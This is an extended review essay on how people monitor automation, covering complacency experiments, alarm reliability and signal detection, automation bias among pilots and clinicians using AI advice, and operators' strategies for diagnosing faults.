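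The results of the flight simulation fit this defence only in part. If people decided how often to look by how often the automation failed, those whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block should have looked most and detected most. The variable group, whose automation missed an average of four and a half, should have come in the middle. Instead, the variable group did better than the constant group at either level of reliability, without measurable harm to its other tasks. Changing reliability may itself be a good reason to look, because the operator can never finish learning how far to rely on the automation, but this does not explain why people detected so few failures when their automation was missing nearly half the malfunctions.

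The critics are right, however, that the experiments cannot establish how often participants should have checked for faults. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other tasks and stated no penalty for missing a fault, which went away after ten seconds if nobody noticed it. The experiments are good evidence that unchanging automation makes busy people detect fewer failures, but much weaker evidence that those people were acting unreasonably.

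To distinguish complacency from sensible sampling, an experimenter would have to record where people look and set a standard for how often they should look. The experimenter can calculate the best interval between looks after fixing how often errors occur, how long they stay visible, and what participants lose by missing one or by neglecting another task. Participants are complacent if they know these conditions and look less often than the standard requires, but not if they look often enough and miss an error by chance.

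The experimenter could also raise the penalty for a miss, or make the automation less reliable, and tell participants about the change. Participants who are sampling sensibly will then look more often, so complacency is the better explanation if they don't. Eye tracking would also identify people who looked at the failed display but didn't notice anything wrong, and looking more often might not help them.

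### Looking without recognising

The Royal Majesty's chief officer did look for outside evidence of the ship's position. He saw a radar target at about the time and place where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, and took it to be that buoy. The Safety Board found that it was a different buoy, several miles away. The target could have revealed the error, but he read it as confirming the ship's position.

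Airline pilots do something similar with the displays that show what their automation is doing. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a full simulator for an hour and faced several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of the automation's mode. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected themselves, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own. In other cases they looked at the mode indication but did not think it through far enough to see what the aircraft would do next.

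In effect, the pilots were checking the automation's results more than its behaviour. This is sensible, since a wrong speed or altitude is what endangers an aircraft, but it means that they may discover a wrong mode only when the aircraft starts to do something unwanted. Sarter and colleagues attributed the problem partly to displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes, which looking more often would not close. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) likewise say that monitoring is affected by how noticeable the automation's state indicators are, as well as by workload and the automation's reliability and consistency.

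Some errors are hard to recognise because they change little at first. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during final approaches. It either went dead, so that it no longer controlled one axis of the aircraft's movement, or let the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 dead failures but only 5 of the 216 slow drifts. Without a warning light, they took an average of about 16 seconds to detect a dead failure and 7 seconds to detect a drift. When the autopilot goes dead, an aircraft in trim flies on much as before, so for a while nothing looks wrong.

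Beringer and Harris (1997) found an even wider range of response times among 24 pilots of small aircraft. When a fault rolled the aircraft rapidly, every pilot responded within 5 seconds. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, slowly drifted from the correct reading, they took between 13 and 263 seconds. The drifting indicator is more dangerous in one respect, because pilots use it to judge whether anything else is wrong.

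### What happens in the brain

Researchers have used electrodes on the scalp to look for electrical signs that the brain has recognised an error. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, review the signals that follow a person's own errors. A negative signal peaks near the front and centre of the head about 80 milliseconds after a wrong response. A positive signal follows at around 350 milliseconds and varies with how aware the person is of the error. One theory is that the early signal reflects a mismatch between the intended response and the actual one. People who watch another person or a machine make an error produce similar signals, although they have no intended action of their own to compare the error with. In an earlier experiment by the same group, one of the later signals was weaker when a machine made the error than when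 a person did.

*Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic task. Eighteen people each supervised a simulated aircraft through 300 turns to avoid an obstacle, and judged whether each turn would take it into another one. Brain responses to errors were smaller than responses to correct turns, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But errors produced more theta activity, a slow rhythm that other researchers associate with the need for mental control. Early theta activity declined by the end of the experiment, which might be a sign of flagging supervision.

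The task was very different from watching for a silent failure. Forty percent of the turns were wrong, the display froze until the participant answered, and participants knew they had to judge every turn. The signals might eventually help distinguish an operator who looked and recognised an error from one who looked and did not. The experiment does not show that they would do so when errors are rare and the operator is busy with something else.

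### Whether controlling by hand helps people notice

A person who controls a system by hand can feel or see how it responds to each movement, which gives them evidence that a person watching it lacks. In 1978, Kessel and Wickens tested the value of this evidence with a tracking task in which the system suddenly began to respond differently to control movements. According to Gawron, people noticed the change faster and more accurately when they controlled the system than when they watched an automated version. They detected it just as well with a joystick that offered no resistance, although Kessel and Wickens had suspected that the feel of the joystick revealed the change.

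In a 1980 experiment, people had to detect failures while doing a second task. Mental arithmetic made people monitoring an automated system worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. For people controlling the system by hand, the tracking task was the one that impaired detection. Automation had changed which kind of extra work interfered with detection, so a manager who gives pilots or plant operators more calculations because a machine has taken over manual control may be making them worse at noticing its failures.

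Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite of Kessel and Wickens. They had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, with the automation controlling all, some or none of the aircraft's movement. Pilots missed failures only on an axis they were controlling by hand, and they also took longer to detect failures there.

William Rouse, an engineer who reviewed both sets of studies in 1981, suggested that controlling by hand helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. His explanation fits both results well, since landing an aircraft blind is far more demanding than a laboratory tracking task. It also means that neither result supports a general rule about whether operators should control by hand.

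The 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens avoids this difficulty. Earlier practice by hand made people better at detecting failures in an automated task. Everyone was only watching when the failures came, so the people with manual practice had no extra cues from the joystick and no extra work. They had apparently learned how the system should respond and could tell when it did not. Operators can use that knowledge while monitoring, even where also controlling the process by hand would be too much work.

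## Judging an alarm or recommendation that may be wrong

An alarm or recommendation helps an operator find a problem, but the operator must still decide whether to believe it. The operator can act on it, reject it, or first check it against other evidence. Checking takes time and helps only if other evidence is available. A doctor can usually go back to the scan, but a pilot whose collision-avoidance system issues a climb command has a few seconds to respond and may never see the other aircraft.

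### How often an alarm is true

An alarm system is correct when it sounds for a fault (a hit) or stays quiet when there is none (a correct rejection). Its two possible errors are staying quiet during a fault (a miss) and sounding when there is none (a false alarm).

Most alarms compare a measurement with a threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account, starts from the fact that readings with a fault overlap with readings without one. Burnt toast can put more smoke in the air than the first minute of a real fire, so no threshold separates fires from harmless smoke perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms. A detector's ability to distinguish faults from normal conditions is called sensitivity, written d′, and is measured as the number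 of standard deviations between the average reading with a fault and the average reading without one.

How much operators should trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases contain a real fault, and that the alarm sounds in 90% of those and in 5% of the other 990. It will sound for 9 real faults and in about 50 cases without a fault, so only about 15% of the alarms are true. This happens even though the detector is fairly good, because cases without a fault far outnumber real faults.

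If the readings with and without a fault follow normal curves of equal spread, this alarm has a d′ of about 2.9. The table compares different thresholds for the same detector. The last column shows how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for that threshold to be the best choice.

| False alarms per 100 fault-free cases | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
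|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8 | 198 | 5% | 610 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 50 | 15% | 58 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 10 | 42% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 1 | 81% | about 1 |

A designer who considers a missed fault 600 times worse than a false alarm is right to build a system in which 95% of the alarms are false, provided that somebody acts on every alarm. But people who work with such a system soon stop acting on every alarm.

### When ignoring alarms is reasonable

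If 15% of alarms are true, responding to one is worthwhile only when ignoring a real fault would do more than about six and a half times as much harm as responding. Many faults are not that serious. Responding also takes time from other work. At five minutes each, the alarms in the example would take almost five hours.

An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 85% of them but will miss all nine faults the system detected. Experience may not correct this habit, because ten alarms in a row have roughly a one in five chance of all being false, and an operator who has just had ten false alarms has some reason to expect another.

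This becomes disastrous when the faults differ in seriousness but the alarms sound alike. Suppose eight of the nine real faults are trivial and the ninth is a fire. Ignoring the alarm nearly always does little harm, even in most cases where the fault is real, but the operator cannot tell from the sound whether this one is the fire. Each response also takes the operator's time and interrupts their work, while passengers or patients bear most of the harm from a fault that nobody attended to.

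A quick check against a second source can help an operator judge which alarms are real. Suppose the second source is as accurate as the alarm and its errors are independent of the alarm's. If it also indicates a fault, the chance that the fault is real rises from 15% to about 77%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 2%. The operator can then respond only to the few alarms that the second source confirms, but will wrongly dismiss about one of the nine real faults.

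In this example, the alarm is far more trustworthy when it is silent than when it sounds. Only one of the roughly 940 silent cases contains a fault. An operator who understood these figures would be sceptical when the alarm sounded and would do little checking while it was silent.

### What false alarms and misses do to behaviour

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert comes. In principle, more false alarms should lead an operator to comply less but not to rely less, and more misses should lead the operator to rely less.

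Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if its value left a safe range. One group had no aid. The other groups had an aid that announced failures in a recorded voice and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of the 80 trials. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

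People with the miss-prone aid adjusted to it much as they should have. When it sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect aid. When it was silent, they watched the gauge and caught 95% of its misses.

False alarms hurt performance more. People who had received many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, while people with no aid noticed comparable failures in 0.91 seconds. Even so, those who had received many false alarms accepted 35% of them and were worse than people with no aid at telling failures from normal readings. Their tracking also suffered while the aid was silent, although the aid never missed a failure and they had no need to look at the gauge.

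Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may disrupt other work, or that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust everything the aid does. People responded slowly, which counts against another possible explanation, that they look at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded where pilots looked while flying simulated unmanned aircraft. Frequent false alarms led them to look more at the instruments the aid was supposed to monitor for them and less at their other tasks.

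The students' experiment does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in general. Half of its trials contained a real failure, so even the aid prone to false alarms was right 56% of the time when it sounded, far better than many alarms in real use. Each group had only eight people, and the two imperfect aids did not differ significantly in their effect on tracking. Participants also lost little by missing a failure. In a chemical plant, an alarm that never misses a failure may be worth an extra second before each response.

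Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, put younger and older adults in a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. Participants developed different habits in using the system depending on which errors it made and whether an alarm was sounding. Older adults took longer to adapt, but were as willing as younger adults to use automation that was reliable enough to save them work. Participants who had driven farm vehicles were less likely than the others to rely on the alarms. Both the error rate and the timing of errors affected how reliable people thought the system was. More recent errors lowered their opinion more, so two operators with identical equipment could reasonably disagree about how good it is.

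High workload can instead lead people to accept alarms they ought to check. McBride, Rogers and Fisk reported in 2011 on younger and older adults who used an aid that was right 70% of the time. Younger adults complied with it more when they were busier, even when this made their performance worse. Older adults complied with it and relied on it at much the same rates whatever the workload. Accepting an alarm can take less effort than finding out whether it is false, which may explain the younger adults' behaviour. A manager therefore cannot assume that years of false alarms have made operators sceptical, because an operator who ignores alarms on a quiet shift might obey them without checking on a busy one.

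### How reliable an aid has to be

If a poor aid can leave people worse off than no aid, there should be some level of reliability at which it neither helps nor harms them. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses problems and estimated this level at about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which draws partly on the same work, gives about 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid that is less reliable than this.

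These figures are averages over different tasks, and reliability is a poor summary of an alarm when faults are rare. The alarm in the worked example is right in 95% of cases, well above either figure, yet 85% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99% of cases. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, two aids were both 60% reliable, but people with the aid prone to false alarms detected failures worse than people with no aid, while those with the aid prone to misses did not do significantly worse.

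The reliability of a particular system can be hard to determine. Researchers for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, looked for an acceptable level of accuracy for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, and noted that its measured accuracy could be very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. A buyer can test an aid more soundly by having operators do the job with and without it, with faults about as frequent as in real use, and counting misses and unnecessary responses separately.

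Operators can still underuse an aid that passes this test. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave people an aid that had a d′ of 3, about as sensitive as the alarm in the example, and that showed a confidence level for each judgement. The study then compared their results with several models of how well a person and an aid could combine their information. People using the aid performed close to the least efficient models and, relative to what was possible, worse than pairs of people working together. Underusing good advice is therefore as real a problem as accepting bad advice, and simply telling operators to be more sceptical may replace the second problem with the first.

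### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in pilots and students. This bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines in Mosier's terms. An omission error is missing something the automation failed to flag, and a commission error is giving up a correct judgement because of an incorrect automated cue. Omission errors resemble the missed silent failures in the complacency experiments, but a commission error requires the person to do something.

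In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated airliners fly simulated flights. During the flights, a message falsely reported an engine fire although the other engine indications were normal. Pilots shut down the engine. When they later explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs that they had expected to see but that had not been there. Pilots' own accounts are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they checked a warning, and an investigator who has only those accounts may wrongly conclude that the crew verified it.

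The researchers told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so these pilots may already have been more careful.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this in 1999 with a study of students doing a simpler flight task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored less well than those without one. Some followed the aid's recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

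This last result is better evidence of bias than the engine shutdowns, because the students had conclusive evidence in front of them and overrode it. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine has made an error, but an airliner can fly on one engine, and an ignored engine fire could destroy the aircraft. If most such warnings are true, acting on them may be the right policy even though some are false.

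Some of what researchers measure as automation bias is probably a willingness to accept advice from any source that seems competent. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and others gave clinicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

### Wrong advice with a confidence figure attached

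Displaying an aid's confidence might help people tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with 56 students who steered a ship on a screen to avoid another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right in 32 scenarios and was wrong in eight. Half the students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation.

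Participants followed correct advice about 75% of the time and wrong advice about 57% of the time, so they evidently recognised some of the errors. The confidence figure made no significant difference. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the figure followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not see it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

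The confidence figure gave participants little help in judging Caskade's recommendations. Caskade displayed a confidence of 65 to 69% on the hardest problems, where it was wrong 41% of the time, and 75 to 80% on the easiest, where it was never wrong. Someone who believed these numbers would have had no strong reason to treat the two groups of recommendations differently. The result is therefore evidence against this particular display more than against confidence ratings in general.

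It is also unclear how bad the wrong advice was. The experimenters judged each turn on a combination of the distance between the ships, the delay and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. According to their averages for the wrong-advice trials, the ships passed well over twice as far apart when participants followed the advice as when they rejected it. The compliance rates on those trials, 46% for left turns and 54% for right turns, also cannot average to 57%. The safest reading is that people accepted roughly half of the wrong recommendations and that doing so was not obviously dangerous.

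A different kind of transparency seemed to work better. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that Caskade took the collision rules into account. These rules favour turning right, so people tend to distrust a recommendation to turn left. Participants followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85% in the earlier study. These comparisons are between separate studies, so they are suggestive at best. But unlike a percentage, the explanation addressed a specific doubt that participants had.

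### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

Students in a simulator have little at stake and little knowledge to draw on. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, but recent trials in medicine show that automation bias still occurs among experts.

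In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either the original recommendations or a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They intended the errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

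*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the results, reports that physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

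These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. They cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The averages also include participants who didn't consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

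The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its 72 physicians ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy, and those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

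Wrong advice can change a decision without changing the judgement that should support it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave residents (doctors in specialist training) erroneous estimates of cancer risk with breast images. Their scoring of the images did not get significantly worse, but their decisions about what to do for the patient did, so a test of scoring alone would have missed most of the harm. In 19% of the cases where residents categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

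### Whether expertise protects

In the best-known experiment on this question, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. As *Augmentation or erosion* explains, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even these readers misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The suggestions may not have caused all of these errors, because the figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones and not with unaided reading.

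*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how the same readers rated brain scans with and without AI, and included false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. However, the study had only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could account for much of the pattern.

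A much larger study of skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had similar results. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the department of lead researcher Orson Xu, nearly 800 people used an AI that explained its diagnoses in fluent language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu argues that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

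Xu's account would also explain why physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, much like a pilot who knows what speed the aircraft should be flying.

Other results suggest that experts are not always safer. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and others of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share found by the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, found mixed results in the ten studies that examined how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice.

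Experts' resistance to advice can also lead them into error when the advice is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the two conflicted, professors switched to the AI's answer 66% of the time and residents did so about 80% of the time or more. But the AI was usually right. Across all levels of experience, clinicians who accepted its conflicting advice were correct in 96% of cases, and those who rejected it were correct in 32%. Ranking clinicians only by how often they resisted the AI would have put the professors first, even though resisting it usually led to a wrong diagnosis.

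### Planted errors and the errors of real systems

Experimenters who plant errors usually plant many, since they would otherwise need far more participants. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the ChatGPT trial, half of the cases were flawed. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on an AI's own errors. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Accuracy was lower with the AI than without it in 32 assessments, and only 12 met the AI's developers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

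That is about one harmful adoption for every ten wrong answers, a much lower rate than the experiments with planted errors suggest. Developers benefit from a low figure, and a strict definition will produce one. An AI's natural errors may also be easier to spot than errors researchers design to be plausible, or they may occur in cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

Following an AI's advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting their own error in 29 and giving up a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them give up correct answers more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

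## Working out what has gone wrong

An operator who suspects an error may need to find out what it means for the task, where the fault lies and what caused it. Suppose the temperature shown for a chemical reactor starts to climb. For the task, the operator needs to know how soon the reactor could become dangerous and whether the reading is still reliable. The fault could be in the process, if the reaction is giving off more heat than usual; in the automation, if the controller has wrongly closed the cooling valve; or in the display, if the thermometer has failed. If the controller closed the valve, the cause might be a software error, a wrong setting or a loose wire, but the operator can reopen the valve by hand without knowing which.

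Operators sometimes mistake a fault in the instruments for a fault in the plant, or the reverse. Shorrock and Straeter cite Singleton's 1989 description of common diagnostic errors for this point. According to Lees, in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, people have had to deal with instrument failure first, as a separate problem, both when operators diagnosed faults and when computers analysed the alarms. This makes sense because every later step in the diagnosis relies on the readings.

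### When a safe action is enough

An operator does not need a diagnosis if one action is safe under every explanation that is still plausible. Shutting down the reactor is safe whether the reaction, the controller or the thermometer is at fault. But it stops production, and Lees writes that it is not economic to keep shutting a plant down, although sometimes a shutdown is the only option. A diagnosis can prevent an unnecessary shutdown, provided it leaves enough time to shut down if the danger is real.

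Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous ten minutes after a fault begins, and a shutdown takes three minutes to work. An operator who notices the fault at once has seven minutes to investigate. One who notices after five minutes has only two, and one who notices after seven has to shut down immediately.

Sometimes no single action is safe, because the plausible explanations call for opposite responses. Shorrock and Straeter describe a Texas International DC-9 whose stall warning came on during take-off from Denver. Continuing could have been disastrous if the warning was true, as could stopping if it was false. The airspeed and the angle of the nose looked normal, and the crew had met false stall warnings before. They stopped anyway and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft and injuring passengers, and the warning turned out to be false. The crew needed to know whether the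 problem was in the aircraft's flight or in the warning system, though not why the warning had come on, and they had almost no time to find out.

The cause matters most when a fault can spread or return. If one engine stops because its fuel is contaminated, the other may stop too, whereas a broken fuel pump might affect only one. However, the person who needs to know the cause is often an engineer, not the operator.

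### Four ways to find a fault

The quickest of the strategies in Lees's 1980 handbook is to respond to the first alarm with a rule of thumb. An operator who has often seen the reactor's cooling pump stop may restart it as soon as the temperature alarm sounds. This takes very little thought, but it fails when a different fault sets off the same alarm, because the operator recognizes the symptom and sees no reason to look further. The rule of thumb can also be to do nothing. At Bhopal, people did not take the signs of trouble seriously because so many earlier alarms had been false.

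Matching a pattern uses more of the evidence. A rising temperature with a falling coolant flow might be the familiar pattern of a failing pump, but a closing valve could produce the same readings at any one moment. Watching how the readings change may distinguish the two, for instance if the pump slows over several minutes while the valve shuts in seconds. The operator then has to wait for the pattern to develop or have a record of it. Lees valued chart recorders partly because they help people notice malfunctions, and he thought some crowded panels and computer consoles made patterns hard to recognise.

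Pattern matching fails when the fault is new, when two faults overlap, or when the operator expects something else. In *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert describe a 2013 experiment by Casner and others, who had 18 Boeing 747 pilots deal with a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. The pilots coped when the events came as they do in airline training but had difficulty when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, which suggests that practising a pattern does not guarantee that pilots will recognise it when they are not expecting it.

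If-then rules leave the operator less to remember, at least when they are written as a checklist, but they take longer. One wrong answer can also send the operator down the wrong branch. If a diagnosis takes six yes-or-no questions and the operator answers each correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all six right is only about 74%. A failed instrument can produce a wrong answer however careful the operator is, and the rules cover only the faults their author foresaw.

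Crews can run out of time before they finish their procedures. After birds struck US Airways Flight 1549, the crew had about three minutes before reaching the Hudson River and could not complete their checklists. The crew of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with a burst engine, had plenty of fuel and a second crew on board to help, but Haslbeck and colleagues note that they still decided not to work through all the procedures.

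The remaining strategy is to change something and watch the effect. This can produce evidence that watching alone would not. For example, an air traffic controller can ask a pilot to make the aircraft's radar symbol stand out, which does not affect the flight. Opening the reactor's cooling valve to see whether the temperature falls is also a reasonable test, because it is a remedy as well. But a test can make matters worse or obscure the original symptoms, particularly if the operator changes several things at once. Shorrock and Straeter warn that this experimenting can be close to random or panicky behaviour, although it can also reveal how to deal with a failure that nobody had anticipated.

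### Fixation, alarm floods and misleading symptoms

People who settle on an explanation too quickly tend to accept evidence that supports it and reject evidence that does not. Psychologists call this fixation or confirmation bias. Shorrock and Straeter give the example of the Air New Zealand aircraft that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Its crew may have trusted the navigation computers and interpreted what they saw outside to fit the position the computers gave. The Royal Majesty's chief officer made a similar error when he mistook another buoy for the one he expected.

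Evidence that fits an operator's explanation is persuasive even when it fits another explanation equally well. An operator who believes that the reactor's pump has failed will expect the temperature to keep rising, and will see it do so, but the same would happen if the valve had closed. The operator learns more from a reading that would differ between the two faults, such as the current drawn by the pump's motor. If the current is normal, the pump is probably running.

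Singleton thought that fixation was less likely when several people shared the diagnosis, particularly if one of them was independent and in a different place. In the accident and near-miss data that Kanse and van der Schaaf studied, diagnosis tended to involve several people, but mostly from the same operating team. Colleagues who look at the same displays may make the same mistake. Operators' expectations of the equipment also matter. Venda and Lomov found in 1980 that operators were more likely to take over successfully from failed automation if they had thought it more likely to fail.

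Too much evidence can hinder diagnosis as much as too little. During the accident at Three Mile Island, there were so many alarms that the printer recording them fell as much as two hours behind. The order in which alarms arrive can be a good clue to the original fault, but a record that late is no use to operators. An alarm flood therefore undermines the quick strategies first, because the operator cannot tell which alarm came earliest and the pattern changes before anyone has read it. Lees complained that many alarm systems were cluttered even in ordinary use, with some alarms permanently on and others merely reporting equipment status.

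In other cases, the symptoms are clear but misleading because the failure first becomes evident somewhere other than where it happened, much as a heart attack can cause pain in the arm. Shorrock and Straeter call these referred symptoms. Automation makes them more likely by passing data between functions, so one bad sensor can disturb several displays at once. An operator who tries to explain each display separately may look for several faults when there is only one.

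### Automation surprises

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, gives an example in which nothing has malfunctioned. An air traffic controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, and the pilot sets it on the autopilot's control panel. As the autopilot prepares to level off, the controller gives a second altitude, lower than the aircraft's current one. The pilot sets that too, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off. The autopilot had already switched to a mode for capturing the first altitude, and in that mode it did not respond to the second.

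Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such events to a gap between what the crew think the automation is set up to do and what it is doing. They find the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew don't fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the gap from the aircraft's behaviour, sometimes too late to recover.

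Diagnosis also takes more work as the trouble gets worse, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. An unusual or fast-moving situation requires more monitoring, more information and more talk between crew members. If the crew can only find out what the automation is doing by going through several pages of menus, they will have to do so when they have the least attention to spare.

### Twelve pilots and three difficult events

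Nikolic and Sarter's simulator study examined what pilots do after such an event. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario with a co-pilot who was working for the experimenters. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), an earlier paper on the work, identifies the aircraft as a Boeing 747-400. The scenario contained three events that the experimenters expected to cause wrong actions or assessments. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, one was an unexpected and difficult instruction to climb, and the other two tested whether pilots knew what mode the automation was in.

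The researchers compared each pilot's behaviour with a canonical path, an ideal sequence for coping with the event, and interviewed the pilots afterwards to find out how well they understood the system. The pilots seldom followed the ideal sequence. They often detected a disturbance late and rarely tried to diagnose it. In many cases they used a generic recovery strategy that was inefficient for the problem, and they relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences. This reliance is risky if pilots have misunderstood the automation, because they are then depending on the same system to help them recover.

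Overall, though, the pilots completed the scenario successfully. The ideal sequence is a standard of efficiency as much as of safety, and neither skipping steps nor acting before diagnosing is necessarily an error. The study is better evidence that pilots manage without a diagnosis than that acting without one usually leads to bad outcomes.

Nikolic and Sarter blame late detection on the design of the feedback, and say that the delay made the disturbances more severe. They attribute the lack of diagnosis to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and to time pressure. When a display reveals a problem late, pilots have less time to diagnose it, and those who do not know the system well need more. The published summaries do not separate the effects of knowledge and time, which would be difficult with such a small sample.

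Haslbeck and colleagues report that all 12 pilots struggled at some point, which is enough to show that the difficulty is common. If the 12 were typical of Boeing 747 pilots, at least 74% of such pilots would probably struggle with the same scenario (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But if six of the 12 had used a particular recovery strategy, the true share could be from about 21% to 79%. A habit that one pilot in ten has would have a 28% chance of not appearing in the sample.

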